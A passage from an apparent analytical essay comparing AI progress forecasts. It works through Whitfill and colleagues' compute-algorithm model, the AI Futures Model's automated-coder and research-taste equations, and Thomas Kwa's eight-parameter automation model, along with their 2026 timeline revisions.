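The link between compute and algorithms therefore accounts for about three-quarters of each delay.

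The delays also depend on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, to match the flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. If time horizons instead eventually grow faster than exponentially, which METR (2026) also finds plausible, γ would rise and the delays would be shorter than forecast.

A company can also postpone the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. Training used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so there is plenty left to move. Suppose total compute doubles in a year and training's share rises from 10% to 20%. Training compute then grows 4x and experiment compute grows 1.8x. With r at 1.2, the value implied by OpenAI's figures, the time horizon grows about a third faster that year than the rule predicts. Epoch AI expected such shifts to keep training compute growing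 5x a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed.

### Two lines that rose together

The historical record fits equally well with a model in which algorithms improve independently of compute. If S grows 3.5x a year regardless of compute, the first equation still gives a steadily growing time horizon as long as compute grows steadily. Causation could also run the other way, with better AI attracting the money that bought more chips. The number of researchers also rose over the same years.

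The test on Llama and Qwen can't settle this, because it varies compute while holding algorithms fixed. It supports the equation that both versions share but doesn't test the one that differs between them. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the result doesn't favour their model over others with a constant γ.

Some evidence counts against a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. Like *AI 2027*, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds a recent speed-up, with a doubling time of four months since 2024. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027. If the ratio were fixed, this speed-up would have required compute growth to jump from 3.9x a year to about 11x, far above Epoch AI's estimate of 5x for leading language models. Reasoning models arrived in the same period, so either algorithms improved faster without a matching rise in compute, or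 γ changed.

Progress sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times faster than before. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. METR attributes most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing AI research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

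### What the model assumes about AI researchers

The second equation contains no research labour, so in the model a million automated researchers would add nothing to progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for as long as compute limits research. The longest delays are the least secure because, between 2029 and 2033, companies would have AI that completes tasks lasting a week or more, and the model does not include any effect of that AI on research.

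In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson argues that a shortage of compute may not hold back such an explosion until its late stages. If Davidson is right, algorithmic progress could accelerate while compute stays constant.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If labour has two-thirds of the weight in research and r is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, and staff grows 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Even this small difference assumes that hiring continues at its old pace, but a company that cut its spending on chips would probably hire fewer people too.

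Automated researchers would matter more. Suppose AI does all the labour and the number of copies grows with both compute and algorithmic efficiency. With the same estimates, the return to labour alone is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, which is below 1, so there is no explosion on fixed hardware. But the growth rate of S becomes

g_S = r × g / (1 − 0.64) = 2.6 × g

compared with 0.95 × g in the model without labour. The time horizon still grows in proportion to compute, but about 1.9 times as fast for any given rate of compute growth. Compute growth could then fall almost by half before the time horizon grew more slowly than in the original model. These figures treat labour and compute as moderately good substitutes (σ = 1), which Whitfill and Wu's data neither confirm nor exclude.

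### Another way compute could drive algorithms

Compute could also affect algorithmic progress through the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from Gundlach and colleagues to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. If training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

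Measured by doublings, holding compute fixed removes about half of algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model it would eventually remove nearly all of it, and in a model where algorithms advance independently of compute it would remove none. The remaining half is probably an overestimate, because researchers found some of those methods with the help of growing compute, and most of it comes from a single advance, the transformer. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year, which suggests fast progress at small scale.

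Forethought thinks large training runs may also make good ideas easier to notice. A rough first version of a new method will beat a well-tuned older one if the new method gives a 100-fold gain, but may not if the gain is only twofold. More compute would then lead to more discoveries even if researchers ran no more experiments. It could also let researchers test methods that nobody can test today, so past progress at fixed compute is an uncertain guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing at a much higher level.

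Limits on compute would work better the more they also slowed algorithmic progress. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year. At that rate, developers under the cap would use compute ten times as efficiently after about two years. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months under the cap, that would take 3.6 years, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

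### Evidence that could separate the two versions

A slowdown in compute growth would directly test whether algorithmic progress depends on it, but not quickly. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would double every 14 months if algorithmic progress slowed with it, and about every nine months if it didn't. After two years, the time horizon would have grown 3.3-fold in the first case and 5.8-fold in the second. The actual gap would be smaller, because algorithmic progress would take months to respond to the slowdown. Comparing companies whose compute grows at different rates could give an earlier answer, as long as they don't copy one another's methods.

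As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes, companies could run the test themselves by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments, perhaps with AI supplying the extra labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is right, doubling compute alone should help almost as much as doubling both, and doubling researchers alone should hardly help.

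## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

After finding that *AI 2027*'s timelines model ignored the rising difficulty of research, AI Futures Project built a new model instead of patching the old one. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses one set of equations for the years before and after AI takes over AI research. *AI 2027*'s supplements had treated these two periods separately.

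The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself with no human researchers involved. The equations are the same throughout, and the stages run between these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff, using 5% of its compute |
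| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste as well, which makes human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

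An automated coder is easier to build than *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder, which also had to supply 30 times as many workers at 30 times human speed. The dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are rougher than the others because the model calculates ability at AI research and converts it to general ability with a crude rule.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

Like the Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model needs an estimate of how much effective compute automation requires. It gets this estimate by extending the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, rather than by starting from the human brain.

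The modellers first calculate how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research, and use this to match each date on METR's graph to an amount of effective compute. They extend the resulting curve to find how much effective compute gives a horizon long enough for an automated coder. In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at that level of effective compute. They choose the rest of the curve to match their estimate of how much AI helps programmers today.

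The model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The automated coder's arrival date depends on when effective compute reaches that level, so it moves later if spending slows and earlier if AI speeds up research.

Nobody knows how long the horizon has to be. Kokotajlo's median was three years of work, and Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. They also had to decide whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, as they had assumed in *AI 2027*.

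A simple calculation shows how much the shape of the curve matters. Suppose the horizon was half an hour at the end of 2025 and an automated coder needs three working years, or 6,000 hours. The horizon must then double 13.6 times:

| | First doubling takes 5.5 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes equally long | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |

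Kokotajlo made the same comparison in the full model. With his usual settings, the automated coder arrives in late 2029. If the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate instead, it arrives in 2034, or in 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months. His date of 2034 is later than the 2032 in the table, probably because growth in compute and staff slows in the full model.

Thomas Kwa, who later built the simplified version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also found that the date depends heavily on how much harder or easier each doubling gets. Existing time-horizon data do little to constrain this, because curves that nearly match at horizons of minutes and hours diverge at horizons of years.

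Kokotajlo doubts that he should have kept the three-year requirement when he switched curves. He usually takes a time horizon to mean that, for tasks much longer than the horizon, an employer would do better to hire a person. Anyone who keeps the exponential curve but expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length must interpret the horizon differently, and may therefore need a different requirement.

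He also has doubts about the data. METR appears to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Testing gets more expensive as tasks get longer, and he fears METR might have to stop by 2027, just when the two curves would start to diverge.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmark overstates what AI can do at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed inside the company at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend predict. The AI Futures Model could account for a constant gap between benchmark and workplace performance by requiring a longer horizon, but it could not account for a widening gap this way.

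### How coding, compute and taste combine

Coding consists of many tasks, and people or AI can do each one. Total coding labour is:

L = [∫ (ℓᵢ + ηᵢ·cᵢ)^(−2) di]^(−1/2)

Here ℓᵢ is the human labour on task i, cᵢ is the compute that runs AI on it, and ηᵢ is the labour that a unit of that compute supplies. The value of ηᵢ is zero until effective compute reaches the task's threshold, and then rises as AI improves. The company divides its people and AI among the tasks in the way that gives the most coding labour.

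The exponent of −2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/3, half the value in the Full Takeoff Model, so the tasks AI can't do are a tighter bottleneck. If AI can do half of all coding tasks, unlimited copies of it raise coding labour at most 2.8-fold, and if it can do 90% of them, the limit is 32-fold.

Coding labour and compute together determine experiment throughput, X, the amount of experimental work a company gets through:

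X = [α·(Cₓ^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Cₓ is the compute for experiments, and α is its weight. The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. For example, 100 times as many coders working in parallel have the same effect as making the existing ones ten times faster. The value of ρ implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.87 between compute and coding, which limits how far coding alone can speed up research.

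The modellers are very unsure about this limit. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate. Setting α to give a limit of 20, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, produces these results:

| Change | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labour | 1.5x |
| 100 times the coding labour | 2.1x |
| 10,000 times the coding labour | 3.9x |
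| 10 times the compute for experiments | 2.5x |

Research taste, T, multiplies throughput, and the product drives algorithmic efficiency through the Jones equation:

dS/dt ∝ T × X × S^(1−β)

Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how well AI codes and chooses experiments in the next step. In this equation, progress is proportional to taste, the skill of choosing experiments, so a team that chooses experiments twice as well makes progress twice as fast with the same chips and programmers.

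The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. In the example above, a company would need more than 6,000 times as much coding labour to speed up research by the same factor.

An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of the resulting team. An AI at the human median raises that average by only about 12%, since the better half of the staff stays. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one at the 99.9th percentile replaces almost everyone and raises it 3.4-fold. Taste therefore adds little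 acceleration until AI surpasses most of the staff, after which it quickly becomes the main source.

The modellers support the shape of this curve with a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggest that each standard deviation is worth about the same near the top of the human range as lower down. They have no such evidence beyond the human range. At three times the 99.9th percentile's distance from the median, the formula gives a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, times the median. The model caps taste, but nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist.

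The model also simplifies by assuming that the company always divides its compute in the same proportions between training, experiments and automated coders. A real company with more coding labour than it could use would probably move some compute from automated coders to experiments. The modellers wanted to include this but ran out of time, and they expected it to matter less than other improvements.

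### A singularity from taste alone

AI Futures Project asks whether, once AI does all the research, better research taste could keep progress accelerating without more chips or better coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. It resembles a software intelligence explosion, except that taste is the only part of the loop that improves.

With throughput and training compute fixed, taste depends only on S. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, so that T is proportional to S^m. The growth rate of S is then:

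(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, meaning taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Lifland's median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes taste 19% better but the next percentage gain 24% harder to achieve, so progress slows.

AI Futures Project expresses the result in terms of uplift, its new name for the progress multiplier. When taste is the only thing improving, uplift doubles whenever taste does. The length of each doubling relative to the last is:

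b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's medians give b = 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 3.7 years at b = 1.2 and 1.4 years at b = 0.7.

The simulations vary widely around the median. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Fast takeoffs are more common when AI arrives early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than *AI 2027*'s median. This is partly because the modellers assumed that AI which learns to code quickly probably also acquires taste quickly.

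The rate at which research taste improves determines m and affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. The modellers estimated this rate from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, because feedback on a choice of experiment is slow and hard to score.

Later estimates show how close the median is to the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gave separate values for the speed at which AI's taste improves and for the advantage of top researchers over median ones. Lifland raised both of his after seeing unpublished tests of AI's research taste by an organisation called P-Zero Research. Putting each set of values into the formula, with β unchanged, gives:

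| Estimate | Rate of improvement in taste | Advantage of top researchers | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the revision | 2.1 | 3.7x | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4x | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35x | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4x | 0.89 |

With Halstead's or Kokotajlo's values, the median case becomes a taste-only singularity. All three forecasters chose their values from largely the same limited evidence, so we can't yet use the model to determine which side of the threshold is more likely.

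In the model, AI can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone would keep research accelerating. Research can also keep speeding up because companies keep buying chips and coding keeps getting cheaper. With Lifland's original settings, half of the simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence within about five years, including many with no taste-only singularity.

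Lifland's forecast is faster than the model's. He raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in running the rest of the economy. Chip factories take a long time to build, so his adjustment is larger for the three-year figure.

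The August version also corrects an assumption that made very fast takeoffs too likely. In the original version, a company benefited from each new algorithm immediately. The new version simulates the training run needed to build the algorithm into an AI model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Ord examined the same delay.

### The five-year shift from AI 2027

With Lifland's median inputs, *AI 2027*'s time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model gives December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the difference of about five years as follows:

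| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mostly those governing the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

This comparison uses the faster-than-exponential version of the old method because the new model's median curve has a similar shape. The delay is 3.25 years when measured against the old method's exponential version, which gave September 2028.

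The two years from weaker acceleration are due to two changes. The new model includes the growing difficulty of research and a smaller contribution from AI on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of the second change corrects the interpolation bug that titotal's critique revealed. The other half comes from a lower estimate of how much partly automated coding speeds up research.

Only 0.6 years of the shift came from observing AI progress, because horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the authors expected. The rest came from correcting errors, adding missing inputs and changing estimates. The authors say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

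Personal forecasts moved less than the model's, because Lifland had never fully trusted the old model and had set his own date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He also adjusted the new model's forecast, moving the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to 2032, partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

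### Revisions in 2026

Within a few months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

New data caused most of this revision. METR had released a new version of its test, on which the trend was steeper, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. In December, Kokotajlo had thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because he attributed the recent speed-up to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain once it used most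 of their training compute.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, mainly as a judgement based on how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the new doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by less than two more months. The measured trend therefore affected the date much more than his impression of one model did, though choosing four months as the underlying rate also took some judgement.

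Among other evidence, the update mentions that annualized revenue from Anthropic's coding tool had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, an automated coder would arrive in 2028.

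In August the dates hardly moved, but the authors changed how they set the requirement for an automated coder. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, the time left is:

D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x from an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 21 months, or about May 2028.

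The requirement matters less in this method than in the time-horizon method. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the value in the full model, adds three and a half months. In the time-horizon method, raising the requirement from one year to 130 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months.

The disadvantage is that uplift is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. If uplift in August was 1.2x instead of 2x, and Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, the forecast date is a year later.

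The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason for more confidence because he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The methods also share the same projections of compute and the same equations for research, so an error in either could affect all three.

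The largest revision came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

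Their most important new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
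|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

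The filtered model gives an earlier date than the simple extrapolations for two reasons. The extrapolations ignore any further acceleration from AI, and in the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. P-Zero Research's early results offer some support for the second, since they put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May moved the filtered dates later.

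New evidence prompted this revision too, but the decisive number depends partly on judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the true speed-up is at the low end, the filter has kept the wrong simulations.

Filtering also relies on the model being right about everything except its inputs. When something happens to which the model gave a very low probability, the inputs may have been off, in which case the surviving simulations are a good guide. The equations could also be wrong, and then a simulation can match November's speed-up and still forecast the next year poorly. Lifland and colleagues examined both the inputs and the equations but reached no firm conclusion. The extrapolations that don't use the model therefore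 support a date in the second half of 2027 more strongly than the filtered result supports February.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change in forecasts but thinks forecasters should have made much of that change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how quickly their research was speeding up.

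## An eight-parameter model and what its results depend on

Thomas Kwa's simplified model, which METR published in February 2026, forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model doesn't use the time horizon, because one time-horizon input could move the larger model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It starts instead from uplift, which is a more direct measure of how much of the work AI already does.

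### Two equations

The first equation gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / (C·S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour and f is the automated share. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This is the Jones equation with two research inputs.

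People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L / (1 − f) of labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough that they never hold up the rest, so the amount of AI labour doesn't appear in the equation.

In the second equation, C·S is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. It is easier to use when rearranged:

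f / (1 − f) = (C·S / E_half)^v

The left-hand side is the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), this ratio rises 2.7-fold, enough to go from 50% automation to 73%. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow 17-fold for each such rise.

Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it fits the intuition that once AI does most of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. At 1/v = 2.85, each OOM of effective compute in that range automates about 55% of what is left. Going from 20% to 99% automation takes 7.4 OOMs, whereas Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was 4 OOMs.

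### Inputs and cautious assumptions

Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
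| Rate at which ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute C | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

The simulation draws each uncertain input independently, favouring the middle of its range.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects measurements that can be compared with some of these values. Total staff at the leading labs grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, so Kwa's doubling is a little cautious. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is near the top of Kwa's range for labour. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5x a year for pretraining at small scale to 10x a year for all stages of training together. Kwa's 5x falls within that range.

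The note lists three assumptions as deliberately conservative:

- The time horizon doesn't grow faster than exponentially. The model instead starts with efficiency growing 5x a year.
- AI never automates all of AI research, though it gets ever closer.
- Extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. The speed-up in labour is therefore at most 1 / (1 − f), a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. At 90% automation it is 10x, compared with 32x for coding in the AI Futures Model.

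METR's revised version, dated 11 February, keeps only the last two. One simplification instead pushes the forecast towards earlier dates. The first equation multiplies labour and compute together, so enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either can hold research back even when the other is plentiful.

### The forecast for 2032

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, in the middle of the year according to one part of the note and late in the year according to another. In most simulations, algorithmic efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035, though the note elsewhere gives 100 million as the upper end. Research input, the product of the labour and compute terms, rises 300- to 3,000-fold over the same period. Kwa concludes that existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s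 even without full automation or superhuman research taste.

A short calculation shows where the date comes from. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks was then 0.6, and at 99% it is 99. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year, and the wait is:

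T = (1/v) × [ln 99 − ln 0.6] / [ln 5 + ln 2.6] = (1/v) × 5.11 / 2.56 ≈ 2.0 × (1/v) years

In the full model, unlike in this shortcut, automation speeds up research, ideas get harder to find, and growth in compute and staff slows after 2029. The last column below shows the numerical solution to both equations, with every input except 1/v set to the middle of its range.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Wait at constant growth | Date at constant growth | Date from the full equations |
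|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100x | 3.0 years | Start of 2029 | End of 2028 |
| 2.85 | 2 million x | 5.7 years | Late 2031 | Mid-2032 to early 2033 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion x | 8.4 years | Mid-2034 | 2037 or 2038 |

The ranges in the last column come from starting the slowdown at either the beginning or the end of 2029. If automation is fast, AI reaches 99% before the slowdown, and the two methods agree. If automation is slow, most of the progress happens while compute is growing 2x a year or less, and the shortcut gives a date three or four years too early.

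The starting share matters much less. With 1/v at 2.85, the shortcut gives 6.3 years from 25% automation and 5.1 years from 50%. The growth rate of S matters more, although Kwa fixes it at 5x a year. At 3x the wait is 7.1 years, and at 10x it is 4.5 years. A forecaster who changes this rate should probably change v as well. If S has been growing faster than Kwa thinks, the automation seen so far took a larger increase in effective compute, so each OOM automates less.

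### What moves the date

Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and draws the others at random. The date changes most with 1/v and β. The median date stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6. At that value, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. Raising β to 0.9 gives 2034. Kwa concludes that the date would fall after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns also diminish strongly.

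β is missing from the shortcut, but it determines how long growth of 5x a year can last. Efficiency growth tends towards the growth of research input divided by β. Leaving automation aside, Kwa's paths for compute and staff could eventually sustain about 15x a year before 2029 if β is 0.3, but only 2.2x if β is 1. After the slowdown the corresponding rates are about 5x and 1.6x. A high β therefore means that the 5x of January 2026 was temporary, produced by inputs that had recently grown unusually fast.

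The share of the returns that goes to labour has little effect. Kwa's explanation is that labour and compute both grow quickly, so it hardly matters which gets more weight. In the midpoint run, research input rises nearly 600-fold by January 2035:

| Source | Growth, 2026 to 2035 | Effect on research input |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 950x | 110x |
| Human staff | 14x | 1.8x |
| Automation, 1 / (1 − f) | 175x | 3.0x |

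Staff and automation together multiply labour by about 2,500, which is close to compute's 950x growth on a logarithmic scale. With these growth figures held fixed, raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 increases the growth in research input only from about 530x to 650x.

The same table shows that the model contains little acceleration. By 2035, AI has multiplied human labour by 175, but this makes research only three times as fast, because α is about 0.2. Removing automation's effect on research from the midpoint run would delay 99% automation by less than a year. Efficiency growth falls over the period, from 5x a year to about 2.5x, because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research input.

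Basil Halperin, an economist who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested the model further after it came out. Economists tend to expect bottlenecks between labour and compute to be decisive, so Halperin replaced the product in the first equation with a form in which either input can limit the other. This delayed the predicted date by perhaps two years. Kwa had expected a small effect because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

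Halperin then set β so high that algorithms stopped improving, which means the first equation no longer affected the result. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045. Growth in compute and the shape of the automation curve are both assumptions, and together they produce much of the result. Halperin didn't know how to judge whether the curve is plausible.

This weakens Kwa's broader claim that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and the labs run out of new things worth spending on. The sensitivity analysis supports the claim within one family of curves. If the last few percent of research are much harder to automate than the logistic implies, the date could be far later even with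 every listed input unchanged. Kwa spent about 15 hours building and writing up the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates.

### Why progress does not run away

Suppose compute and human staff stop growing, so that only software can improve. Near full automation, the unautomated share shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), and the first equation becomes:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(αv − β)

Growth accelerates only if αv is larger than β. Within Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.35 / 1.5 = 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no simulation can produce a software intelligence explosion. The first version of the note said that faster-than-exponential growth was impossible unless the inputs also grew that fast. The revised version says that growth "happens to be" slower than exponential, given the parameters and the lack of research taste. The inequality supports the revised wording, since a small enough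 β would reverse the result.

This condition includes v because Kwa's model assumes that people always do some of the work. Doubling S therefore raises effective labour by at most 2^v, or 1.28x at the midpoint. If AI did everything, doubling S would double the research workforce, and the condition would be that α is larger than β. That holds only when α is near the top of Kwa's range and β is near the bottom. At the midpoints, α is 0.21 and β is 0.65. The low return to labour would therefore still prevent an explosion in most simulations, though research could speed up a great deal when people stopped being the bottleneck.

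Kwa therefore presents the model as a forecast of when research will be automated, not of what happens afterward. The model has no separate term for research taste, which drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model. If superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, progress after automation would be faster than Kwa's model predicts.

Evidence from 2026, though rough, suggests that Kwa's midpoint values underestimate how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The uplift engineers have reported since coding agents launched implies about 9%, or 60% of the required strength, and the figure has been rising. In Kwa's model, the equivalent of that 60%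 is f·αv / β. At the midpoint values it is 4% in January 2026 and approaches 11% as automation nears completion. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 39% in January 2026 and up to 78% near full automation. Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR, call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and uplift among engineers may overstate the effect on research as a whole.

### Past data and present uplift

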